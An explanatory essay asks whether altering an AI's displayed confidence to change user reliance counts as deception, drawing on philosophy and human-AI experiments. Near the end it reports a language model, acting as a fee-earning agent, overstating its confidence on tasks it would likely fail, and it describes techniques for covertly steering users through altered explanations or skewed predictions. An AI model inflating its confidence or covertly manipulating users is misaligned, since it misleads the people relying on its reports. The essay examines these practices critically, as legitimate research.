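# Does deception require a false belief? The case of AI confidence figures adjusted to change user reliance

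## Confidence figures, reliance and the question of false belief

Many AI systems that help people make decisions show a percentage beside each answer to indicate how confident the system is that the answer is right. Suppose a system helps users decide which of two periods a painting comes from, and for one painting it estimates an 80% chance that "Baroque" is correct. Its designer has learned that users who see 80% ignore the advice too often and do worse as a result, so the designer makes the screen show 93%. More users now follow the advice, and more of them finish with the right answer. Nobody tells them that the system computed a different number.

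If a designer adjusts an AI's confidence figures to change how much users rely on it, has the designer deceived them? The case is realistic. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) altered confidence figures in much this way, measured what people then did, and raised the question of whether this misleads users.

The designer's motive for showing a higher confidence figure is that it can make users right more often. On a question with two possible answers, when a user and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the system is right in 80 of 100 such disagreements, and users can't tell its good advice from its bad. If they switch to its answer half the time, they end up right in 50 cases. If the higher figure gets them to switch 70% of the time, they end up right in 62. (Both switching rates are hypothetical.) The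 net gain of 12 comes from 16 more correct answers where the system is right, minus 4 where it is wrong and users would otherwise have kept their own correct answer.

### Calibration and reliance

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) defines an AI system's confidence as an estimate of the probability that the system's decision is correct. The painting case involves two such numbers. The model estimate is the probability that the system assigns to its answer being correct, here 80%. The displayed confidence is the probability shown on the user's screen, here 93%. In most products the two are the same. An adjusted confidence is a displayed confidence that a designer has deliberately made different from the model estimate in order to change what users do.

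Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out correct. About 80% of the answers that a calibrated system marks 80% are correct. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) built calibration into a simulated assistant by drawing a confidence score between 50% and 95% for each problem, then making the assistant's answer correct with that probability. For an overconfident assistant, the score came from the same range, but the answer was correct with a lower probability that the user never saw. The two assistants look alike on any single problem, so telling them apart requires counting the correct answers over many problems.

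The adjusted figure in the painting case works like the overconfident assistant. Of every 100 answers that carry the figure 93%, about 80 are right. That holds only if the model's estimate of 80% is calibrated, and often it would not be. Li and Steyvers (2026) note in *Learning to Trust* that neural networks and large language models are particularly prone to overconfidence. The argument is simpler if we suppose that the 80% is sound, so that the designer's adjustment accounts for the whole 13-point gap.

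Calibration is a property only of a series of answers. Whether or not the painting is Baroque, the result refutes neither 80% nor 93%. A user who follows the system on one painting and turns out to be wrong has therefore learned almost nothing about whether somebody changed the number. Calibration is also different from accuracy. A system that guesses coin tosses and marks every guess 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless.

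Reliance, or deference, is how far a user follows the AI's answer in place of their own. People over-rely when they follow a system that is mistaken, and under-rely when they "ignore correct AI advice" (*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2025). The designer's complaint about the 80% figure is about under-reliance. The usual remedy is a better-calibrated number. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) states the standard view that appropriate reliance requires well-calibrated confidence. The reasoning is that a user who knows the system's real chance of being right can compare it with their own and follow whichever answer is more likely to be correct.

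That reasoning depends on people interpreting a probability correctly and then acting on it. Vodrahalli and colleagues suspect that people often do not, in which case an accurate number can lead to worse decisions than a distorted one. Li and Steyvers separately consider a step between the displayed confidence and the user's choice, which they call perceived accuracy. This is how likely the user thinks the AI is to be right after seeing the figure. One user may see 93% and think "probably about three in four". Another may take the figure at its word, and a third may form no clear view and simply find a high number persuasive. The dispute over deception is about whether a designer can change reliance, which is conduct, while leaving the user's beliefs, including perceived accuracy, free of error.

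### What it takes to deceive someone

On the ordinary definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Edwin Mahon treats this as the traditional definition and then works through objections to it. Any definition that requires the deceived person to acquire or keep a false belief can be called a false-belief definition, though these definitions differ in many other ways.

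The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes the talk is about C. S. Lewis. She has unintentionally given him a false belief, so on the traditional definition she has not deceived him. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not.

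A point of grammar that Mahon takes from Gilbert Ryle is more important for the painting case. "Deceive", like "persuade" or "cure", is a success verb, which means that it applies only if a certain result comes about. "Lie" does not require a result. If Sophie says that she has no homework, hoping that Nicole will believe her, and Nicole does not, Sophie has still lied. But she has not deceived Nicole, because Nicole has not come to believe anything false. Deception can also fail when the listener believes the lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who thinks his comrade is hiding elsewhere sends his interrogators to look for him in the cemetery, where the comrade happens to be. The interrogators believed what the prisoner told them, but it was true, so he lied to them without deceiving them about where the man was.

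It follows that nobody can settle the painting case from the screen and the designer's emails alone. The ordinary definition of deception also requires an effect on the user. If the user never looks at the number, or dismisses it, the designer has tried to deceive and failed, even if the number is wrong and the designer knows it.

Writers on AI have mostly kept the requirement of a false belief while loosening the rest of the definition. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic Deception*, starts from the traditional wording and notes that ascribing beliefs and intentions to AI systems is contested. A widely used definition by Park and colleagues, restated in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), avoids that difficulty by not requiring the AI to have beliefs or goals, and the survey *AI Deception* (2025) does much the same. Both still require that somebody end up with a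 false belief. On this point, the designer therefore faces the same standard in AI research as in philosophy.

The designer in the painting case acts deliberately. Whether a number on a screen counts as an assertion can stay open, because deceiving, unlike lying, does not require a statement. Mahon mentions Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. Cohen and Zultan's *The Deceiving Game* also gives some support to the view that it makes no moral difference whether a person deceives by lying, insinuation or conduct.

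In the painting case, a human designer changed the confidence figure deliberately and with good intentions, which makes it harder to judge than two related cases. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that reports its own confidence and earns a fee whenever the user hands it the task, so it has an incentive to inflate the number and no stake in the user's success. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines the false or inaccurate information that language models produce in everyday use, where there may be no deliberate deceiver.

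### The defence and two replies to it

The designer argues that the higher confidence figure deceived nobody, because it changed what users did without changing what they believed. On this view, deceiving people means giving them a false belief. The higher figure made users follow the system's advice more often, but the designer holds that they could do so without accepting anything false.

Vodrahalli and colleagues supply the best material for this defence, though they do not go so far themselves. They suggest viewing the altered figure as a "nudge", the term that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced for deliberate, subtle and non-coercive influences that help people decide better. They say that a user who sees 0.7 may not fully absorb what it means, and that a changed number could help. The defence adopts the idea of a nudge but omits their concession that in their experiments "the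 AI can mislead the user". They also say that they are not proposing a method for practical use.

This defence is stronger than it first sounds. A user might treat a displayed 80% as if it meant 65%, and a displayed 93% as if it meant 80%. Raising the displayed figure from 80% to 93% would then bring this user's conduct into line with the real odds. The adjustment may not have given the user any false belief about the painting. The user may even have a more accurate view of what matters to the task, which is how likely "Baroque" is to be right.

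One reply to the defence is that the user may well be right about the painting but still has a false belief about the figure. Most people who see "confidence: 93%" would presumably take it to be the confidence the system computed, which it is not. *Beyond Belief* (Harris, 2023) quotes a similar account of disinformation by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which the receiver mistakes a false message for genuine information. On such a view, a user who silently discounts 93% to 80% is still misled about what the number is. More simply, users may believe the 93% and so overrate the answer.

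Anyone who makes this reply accepts the defence's definition but disputes its facts, so the reply depends on what users believe. A user can be unaware that someone changed the figure without believing that nobody did, and a busy user may have no view at all about where the number came from. Anyone who makes the reply must also explain how a degree of confidence can be false, since the result for one painting cannot refute a figure of 93%. Finding out what users believe requires evidence about how they read these displays.

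The other reply is that deception needs no false belief. *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation* (2019) argues that someone can deceive people who are reasoning under uncertainty without adding a false premise to their reasoning, provided the deceiver covertly manipulates their response. On a response-based account, meaning any account on which covertly steering what a person does can be enough for deception, the defence "We changed what users did" comes close to admitting deception. Harris describes a parallel in politics, where people who spread disinformation may aim to change an audience's behaviour by influencing states of mind that fall short of belief.

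Defenders of a response-based account must explain, without appealing to false belief, how altering a confidence figure differs from the other covert ways designers routinely steer people. Setting the system's answer in larger type might raise reliance as much as raising the figure does, yet few would call large type a deception. No survey of users' beliefs could refute the account, since its defenders can grant that every user believes only true things and still hold that the designer deceived those users.

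### Why the word matters

What we call the adjustment matters even if it helps people, because people judge deception, manipulation and helpful design differently. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018), in *Paternalistic lies*, found that people appreciate lies that plainly benefit them but penalise lies that rest on the liar's assumption about their interests. They add that people resented these lies even when the outcome was the one they preferred. The designer of the painting system similarly assumes that users would rather be right more often than see the real number. That is probably true of most users, but not of a student who wants to know when to look something up.

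People view nudges more favourably. *Do People Like Financial Nudges?* (van den Akker and Sunstein, 2025) reports that Australians generally approved of hypothetical financial interventions. That result may not apply directly to altered confidence figures, because the respondents had the interventions described to them, whereas the user who sees 93% does not know the figure has been altered.

A designer could also admit that adjusting the figures is deceptive and argue that it is justified. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, use "benevolent deception" for deception in interfaces that is meant to benefit the user as well as the developer, and they observe that the stigma of the word "deception" has kept researchers from studying it. A designer who takes this position owes users a justification for deceiving them. If the adjustment is not deception,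 the designer does not need that justification, though the adjustment may still need justifying on other grounds.

It would not clear the designer of everything. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) classes deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. In the paper's account, manipulation in general bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by misrepresenting information, and wrongs the person even if the outcome is good. The paper distinguishes this from nudging, which changes how choices are arranged. The 93% figure could plausibly count as deception, another form of manipulation, or a nudge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports little agreement on how to tell which influences are manipulative.

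Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort behaviour or aim to, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The law firm Freshfields reports that the European Commission explains manipulative and deceptive techniques separately, and links deceptive ones to presenting false or misleading information. The ban applies only where significant harm results or is likely, so it is unlikely to cover a system that helps people date paintings. The same adjustment to confidence figures would need closer scrutiny in a tool for medical or financial decisions.

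## How a confidence figure is altered to change how far people defer

The proposal discussed here, to tune a confidence figure to the people reading it, comes from Vodrahalli and colleagues. Earlier research on advice had found that in some settings people rely more on advisers who sound confident. Their new step was to learn from data how people respond to a displayed number, and then to compute which number would lead those people to the best final answers.

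### Predicting how people respond to advice

The painting case resembles one of their four tasks. A participant saw a painting and two possible periods, and moved a pointer along a scale with one period at each end. The midpoint meant complete uncertainty, and a position near an end meant a confident answer. A marker then appeared on the scale to show the advice, and the participant could move the pointer again. In the other tasks, participants judged which of two cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and what income level a person had, based on a description from census data.

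Between 49 and 79 people took part in each task, answering 32 questions each. The researchers produced the advice by averaging the answers of earlier participants who had worked without help, rather than by using an AI model. The resulting advice was roughly calibrated and tended to be less confident on hard questions. The researchers told participants that the advice was right about 80% of the time but gave no feedback on individual questions, so participants could not check the displayed figures against results.

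After seeing the advice, people moved the pointer about half the time, from 35% of the time on the sarcasm task to 56% on the cities task. These moves included switching answers and becoming more or less sure of the same answer. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the pointer and another to predict how far. Both used the person's first answer, the advice, and background details such as age, education and whether the person expected the AI or an average human to do better at the task.

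### The function that changes the number

With a working model of the user, the researchers could ask what the user would do if the screen showed a different figure. They passed every estimate through this function before displaying it:

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A)(α|A| + β)))

Here A is the model estimate written as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that one of the two answers is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The term sign(A) keeps the recommendation the same, so the function can make "Baroque" look more certain but can't change it to "Renaissance". The nonnegative numbers α and β control the size of the change. With α = 1 and β = 0, the screen shows the model estimate unaltered.

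If the estimate is 55%, and α and β are both set to 1 for illustration, the odds are 55 to 45 and A is about 0.20. Adding β gives 1.20, which converts back to a probability of about 77%, so an answer that was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong now looks fairly secure. In the painting case, keeping α at 1 and setting β to 1.2 raises 80% to 93%.

Raising β lifts weak estimates the most, while raising α mainly strengthens estimates that are already fairly high:

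| Model estimate | Displayed with α = 1, β = 1 | Displayed with α = 2, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 92% | 94% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.7% |

The researchers chose the values of α and β that minimised the average predicted loss of the person's final answer. The loss is small when someone is confident and right, and grows steeply when someone is confident and wrong. For each question, the predicted loss was the loss of the first answer, weighted by the chance that the person would keep it, plus the loss of the predicted revised answer, weighted by the chance that the person would change it. They applied the same function to every user.

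The fitted β was large, so the displayed figure jumps as soon as the estimate leaves 50%. With α and β both at 1, for example, no recommendation appears with a confidence below 73%, so users can no longer tell when one is little better than chance. The researchers took the jump to mean that people get little use out of advice below a certain level of confidence.

The loss evaluates only the user's final answer, regardless of whether the displayed figure is accurate or what the user thinks of the AI. The same method could serve other goals, because a designer could replace the correct answer in the calculation with any answer they wanted people to give.

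### What the altered figures did

Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly gave each person the original or the altered advice. Accuracy and confidence in the correct answer rose more with the altered advice on nearly all the tasks. They repeated the test in Britain with 50 people for each of two tasks, using the function already fitted to American data. With the altered advice, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on the paintings task and 1.7 points higher on the cities task. Only about 25 people saw each version of a task, but the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the two countries (p ≈ 0.009). The evidence that people became more confident in the correct answer was far stronger (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹).

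The gains were larger where the advice was better. The advice was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities, but on only 78% of the questions about sarcasm and income. A higher confidence figure makes people follow bad advice as well as good. The network that predicted whether people would shift their answers gave its highest probabilities when the advice was confident and wrong. Most people's first answers were right, so wrong advice usually contradicted them, and people shift most when confident advice contradicts them.

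The painting case supposed that the system was right in 80 of 100 disagreements, but advice can be right much less often in disagreements than it is overall. Unaided participants were right about 64% of the time on paintings and 73% on sarcasm. If their mistakes were independent of the mistakes in the advice, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements over paintings but only 57% of those over sarcasm. Every 100 extra switches to the advice would then bring a net gain of roughly 68 correct answers for paintings and 14 for sarcasm.

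The researchers also compared their function with a much cruder one that showed the same confidence on every painting. They divided 100 people doing the painting task into four groups, two of which saw a constant figure, high for one group and lower for the other. Adjusted for differences in people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with the constant high figure, 28.5 with the fitted function and 19.0 with the unaltered advice. The groups were too small for fine comparisons, but the constant high figure did about as well as the fitted function even though it carries no information about which paintings are hard. This suggests that much of the benefit came simply from getting people to follow good advice more often.

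The constant figure raised accuracy without giving users any information about the particular painting. This seems to weaken the researchers' suggestion that the altered figure is a nudge that helps users absorb what the estimate means. They admit that the change can mislead, which is compatible with calling it a nudge, since a misleading number might work as one. They do not propose the method for practical use, but they argue that designers could deploy it if they had an accurate enough model of human behaviour.

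### Deferring as a change of belief

The pointer recorded how confident participants were in their own final answers. The researchers never asked how likely participants thought the advice was to be right on a given question. The closest question, asked before the task began, was whether the AI or an average person would do better. The results therefore can't show whether the altered figure changed how accurate participants thought the advice was.

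When users defer to the system, their beliefs about the answer change too. Suppose a user starts out 60% sure that a painting is Renaissance rather than Baroque, sees "Baroque, 93%", and ends up 70% sure that it is Baroque. The user's credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1) that the painting is Baroque has risen from 0.4 to 0.7. In this task, deferring to the system is largely a matter of coming to believe that its answer is probably right. So the designer can't defend adjusting the confidence figure by saying that it changed what users did without changing any of their beliefs. The designer would have to make a narrower claim, such as that users' view of the system's reliability stayed the same, or that their new credences were more accurate.

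People can enter an answer they do not believe, so deference is only partly a matter of belief. The pointer also measured credence imperfectly. The bonus rose with reported confidence when an answer was right and fell proportionally when it was wrong, so a participant who cared only about the expected bonus had a reason to move the pointer to the end of the scale whenever one answer seemed more likely than the other. Some of the extra confidence may have reflected a greater willingness to gamble.

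What people do can differ more easily from what they believe when they have to choose an action. Someone can cancel a picnic while still thinking that rain is unlikely. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used tasks of this type. They showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and asked another 175 to play bank officers deciding on loans.

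Nizri and colleagues based their adjustment on prospect theory, a model of choice under risk in which people give high probabilities less weight than they should. On the weighting curve they used, people treat a displayed 80% as about 68%, and they need to see about 91% to treat it as 80%. After calibrating their model, the researchers raised or lowered its confidence figures using an approximate inverse of this curve. People's decisions followed the model's predictions more closely with the altered figures than with figures that were only calibrated, but their ratings of trust in the system did not differ significantly.

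A general rating of trust does not measure how likely someone thinks a particular forecast is to be right, so the designer cannot use unchanged ratings to show that conduct changed without a change in belief. The method's rationale also involves belief, since Nizri and colleagues want users to perceive the probability that the model computed. If the method works as they intend, it makes users' beliefs more accurate. They mainly measured how closely decisions tracked the predictions, which does not establish that the decisions were better.

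### When a higher figure does harm

Other researchers have found that inflated confidence makes people less accurate than calibrated confidence does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 126 people an AI that correctly identified cities in photographs 70% of the time. Its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People who saw the inflated figures took its advice more often, and they followed wrong advice 41% of the time, up from 28%. The AI improved their accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 11.9 points for people who saw calibrated figures. Only 26% of the inflated group recognised that the AI was overconfident.

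The most likely reason for the difference is how good the advice was compared with the user's own judgment. People in this experiment were right about 65% of the time on their own, so an AI that was right 70% of the time could help them little except by signalling which answers were doubtful. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the advice in their tasks was generally better than the people receiving it. They also fitted their function to observed behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues set the average ten points too high. But even a well-fitted function could become outdated, because Li and Steyvers found that people who get feedback learn to correct for an overconfident display.

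### Adjustments that make the figure more accurate

An adjusted confidence figure can be more accurate than the model's original estimate. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) attributes the disappointing results of ordinary calibration to the information that users may have and the model lacks. Suppose that answers a system gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time when an experienced user disagrees. When that user disagrees, 65% is the more accurate figure to show them.

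Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested an adjustment based on this idea. Participants saw some of the cards in a pile and guessed the colour of a card drawn from it, first alone and then after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red. For one group, the researchers recomputed the AI's figures to better match the actual frequencies at each level of the participants' own confidence. That group made the best available guess about 2 percentage points more often than participants who saw the original figures. This small gain came from figures that were more informative about the real odds.

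In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), altering a model's confidence figures made them more accurate but less useful for training people. The researchers showed 300 novices the output of an underconfident model that was 94% accurate at spotting cancerous blood cells. One group saw its original probabilities, another saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and a third saw only its answers. When the participants later worked alone, only those who had seen the original probabilities had become better calibrated. They had not learned which cells were difficult, but seem to have picked up a general habit of caution. The researchers still reject covert misreporting. They want the calibrated figure to remain available and any figure altered for teaching to be openly identified.

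### Steering people without touching the figure

The same technique also works on an AI's explanations. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained a model of how people respond to explanations and then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. Accuracy improved in three of four tasks when they aimed for correct decisions, and people's decisions became significantly less fair in three of the four when they aimed for biased ones. People didn't rate the altered explanations differently from ordinary ones in either case.

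A designer whose interests differ from those of users could skew predictions to influence them. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) analyses mathematically how to do this while keeping the calibration error small enough to preserve users' trust. The AI may also adjust its own confidence figure. When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the role of their fee-earning agent and told it its true chance of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

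Designers can also improve reliance without changing the confidence figure. In *Adjust for Trust*, the simulated assistant gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

A more unusual proposal is to change users' confidence in themselves. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a study in which 121 people predicted share prices from short summaries of company earnings calls, then saw an AI's prediction. When the two predictions differed, people who had been less sure of themselves adopted the AI's answer 42% of the time, and those who had been more sure did so 23% of the time. The researchers infer that lowering people's self-confidence when the AI is right, and raising it when the AI is wrong, could improve team performance by about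 50%.

That figure is an upper limit. It comes from comparing decisions people made with high and low confidence, and the study did not set anyone's confidence. People took correct advice 27.9% of the time when confident and 41.2% when unsure, a relative increase of 47.6%, which the researchers treat as the possible gain from making confident people less sure. To achieve it, a designer would need to control users' confidence completely and know in advance when the AI was right. The researchers suggest influencing confidence by rewriting the summaries in a more positive or negative tone while keeping the facts the same, but tone correlated only weakly with confidence in their data (a correlation of 0.22).

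Self-confidence shaping leaves the AI's figure truthful, but it works by changing the user's belief about how likely their own answer is to be right. The researchers distinguish it from calibration, which would match people's confidence to their performance. Shaping aims for whatever level of confidence produces the desired reliance, so it could leave a capable user doubting a sound judgement. Altering the AI's figure might also change users' self-confidence unintentionally. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) raises the possibility that users' self-confidence drifts towards the confidence the AI displays, which would make them more or less sure of themselves without improving their performance.

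## How people read a displayed probability

Raising a displayed confidence from 80% to 93% inflates a user's view of the system only if the user takes 93% to mean more than the system's real chance of being right. The designer therefore needs to know how accurate users think the system is when they see a given figure. Li and Steyvers estimated this from people's choices and tracked how it changed as people saw an AI succeed and fail.

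### Learning what a confidence figure means

Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each. On each trial, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and a confidence figure rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right, learned the result at once, and earned a cent if the judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence figure could help participants judge the answer. They did not know how accurate the AI was.

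The AI was right half the time, so anyone who always trusted it would score 50%. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four versions of the AI, which attached different figures to its right and wrong answers:

| Version of the AI | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
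| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident AI misled people at first. In the first ten trials, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

The reversed scale was much harder to learn. On it, 44% of participants were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Non-learners were those whose accuracy over the last 20 trials did not exceed 60%, and on the reversed scale they ended up mostly ignoring the figure. People expect a higher figure to mean a more reliable answer, and many could not reverse that expectation in 50 trials. The function g that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted keeps the figures in order, so it produces the kind of distortion that people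 can learn to correct.

However, the experiment made learning unusually easy. With the distributions it used, an answer the overconfident AI marked 90% was almost always right, and one it marked 50% was almost always wrong. Participants only had to find the cut-off between the two, and an ideal observer would have scored 97%. In the painting case, about 80% of the answers marked 93% are right. Over 50 such answers, a user who takes the figure at face value expects three or four mistakes and sees about ten, a noticeable difference. A user who already discounts 93% to 86% expects seven, and the difference between seven and ten could easily be luck. Many users also never find out whether an answer was right.

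### The log-odds formula

Li and Steyvers describe the step from displayed confidence to perceived accuracy with this formula:

logit(v) = b + w · logit(c)

Here c is the displayed confidence, v is the perceived accuracy, and logit(p) is the log-odds of a probability, ln(p / (1 − p)). The number b is the user's baseline trust in the AI, whatever figure it shows, and w is the user's sensitivity to the figure. Someone who takes every figure at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. A positive b raises the perceived accuracy at every figure. A value of w between 0 and 1 shrinks the differences between figures, so that 60% and 90% seem closer together than they are. Someone with w = 0 ignores the figure, and someone with a negative w takes higher figures to mean lower accuracy.

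Before any feedback, participants had an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so only b remains, and the average participant read a displayed 50% as log-odds of 0.60, or about 65%. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, which gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, or about 83%. Very high figures were read as lower than shown, with 95% read as about 93% and 99% as about 98%. A displayed figure of about 87% was read as shown.

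These values do not support the designer's assumption that people underrate an honest 80%. By this formula, the average newcomer also reads 70% as about 77%, which is too high if the figure is calibrated. The averages may not hold for people looking at paintings, because they come from a single artificial task in which people had no opinion of their own.

The researchers also inferred perceived accuracy from people's choices rather than asking them how likely the AI was to be right. Their model assumes that a person who thinks an answer has an 80% chance of being right will accept 80% of such answers. But the payment scheme rewarded accepting every answer that seemed more likely right than wrong, so that person had reason to accept them all. If they did, the model would estimate their perceived accuracy at close to 100%. The model matched people's choices on 75% of trials, so it is a fair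 summary of their behaviour. But it can't test a claim that behaviour changed while belief stayed the same, because it calculates belief from behaviour.

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) use the same formula to describe how an algorithm could steer a decision-maker. In their example, a loan manager has b = 0 and w = 0.5. The algorithm estimates an 80% chance that an applicant will repay, but if the manager sees 80%, he or she decides as though the chance were 67%. If the algorithm reports 94% instead, the manager decides as though the chance were 80%.

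Two different managers fit this description. One sees 80% and believes the chance is about two in three. The other understands 80% correctly but lends cautiously. When the screen shows 94%, the first manager comes to believe the chance is 80%, which is correct, while the second makes the same correct decision but now believes the chance is 94%. So the same adjustment could correct one person's belief and make another's false, even though their decisions would look identical.

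Misreading may be common. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) describes growing evidence that the probability distortions in prospect theory come from how the brain encodes probability rather than from how it computes decisions. In the paper's model, expectations that adapt to the environment also play a role, which fits how quickly Li and Steyvers' participants learned. If people process confidence figures the same way, the loan manager who misreads 80% is the more realistic of the two.

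### Weighing the AI's answer against one's own

Most users have an opinion before they see the AI's answer, and they tend to give their own opinion too much weight. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, asked 89 people to judge which way a field of dots was moving and to state their confidence. Participants then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and could revise their own answer. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the best policy was to move about halfway towards the advice. In the first experiment, people moved only 36% of the way. People typically move between 30% and 40% of the way in experiments of this kind.

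A second experiment tested whether people discount advice because they underestimate their advisers. The researchers ruled this out by telling participants how accurate they and each adviser were. The average weight was 35%, almost the same as before, and participants discounted advice even from an adviser they knew to be 20 percentage points more accurate than they were.

This complicates the designer's diagnosis, because users may under-rely on an honest 80% for reasons other than misreading it. A user can know exactly how good the system is and still prefer their own answer. A higher figure could then overcome that preference only by making the system look better than it is.

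People's confidence in their own answers also affects how they use advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of self-confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. For someone with an even chance of switching, one more point would lower that chance to about 37%. The analysis was exploratory and involved only 27 people, but *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found the same tendency in planning tasks. People who trusted their own planning followed the advice less closely, and people who trusted the AI followed it more closely, though both effects were small.

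Skilled people do this too. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports on trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players saw answers, confidence figures and explanations from AI teammates. Teams failed to adopt correct suggestions more often than they adopted wrong ones (3.9% of opportunities versus 1.7%). When one of two AI teammates agreed with a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. But the players had good reason to be wary of the confidence figures. When humans and AI disagreed, the figures were little better than chance at showing which answer was right.

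Evidence is mixed on how stated confidence affects whether people accept an AI's answer. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped users follow correct suggestions and rely less on wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that stated confidence influenced whether people believed a response was correct, but that the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. The same review describes a study in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept right and wrong answers alike, without making them more accurate.

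A higher figure can even make people less willing to follow the AI. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector on statements about events such as car accidents and surgery. People departed further from the AI's verdict as its confidence rose, especially when it judged that someone was lying. The researchers suggest this is because people overestimate their own ability to spot lies and because accusing someone has social consequences. The scale may also have contributed, since a moderate opinion is further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. Still, raising the detector's confidence figure to increase reliance might have reduced it.

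### Three ways to shift the figure

The following hypothetical numbers illustrate how a designer might adjust the figure in the painting case. Suppose a user has b = 0 and w = 0.7, which makes them warier than Li and Steyvers' average newcomer. The model estimate is 80%, and 80% of such answers are correct. If the screen shows the unadjusted 80%, this user's perceived accuracy is 73%, because the log-odds of 80% are 1.39, and 0.7 × 1.39 = 0.97, which corresponds to 73%.

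A correcting shift adjusts the displayed figure so that the user's perceived accuracy equals the model estimate. To find that figure, the designer inverts the formula: 1.39 / 0.7 = 1.98, which is the log-odds of about 88%. The user then reads the displayed 88% as 80%. A correcting shift can also lower the figure. Li and Steyvers' average newcomer reads an unadjusted 80% as 83%, so the designer would have to show about 76% for them to read it as 80%.

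Suppose the user follows whichever answer seems more likely to be right. A user who is 76% sure of "Renaissance" keeps that answer when the screen shows 80%, which they read as 73%, but defers to the system when it shows 88%. The correcting shift changes what this user does by giving them an accurate view of the system.

Another user with the same b and w is 85% sure of "Renaissance", but is right only 70% of the time when that sure. The system is right 80% of the time, so the user would do better to defer. (Both rates cover all such paintings, not only the ones where the two disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the system is right in about 63% of the disagreements.) With the correcting shift, the user perceives the system's accuracy as 80%, which is still below 85%, so the user doesn't defer. Showing 92% also falls just short, but at 93% the user reads the figure as 86% and defers.

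That is an overshooting shift, an adjustment that improves the user's decision by making perceived accuracy too high or too low. The user makes the better choice because they overrate the system by 6 points, which offsets the 15 points by which they overrate themselves. An overshooting shift can also make perceived accuracy too low. A user who is 60% sure of an answer, but is right 85% of the time in such cases, should not defer to a system that is right 80% of the time. To stop this user from deferring, the designer could show 63%, which the user would read as 59%.

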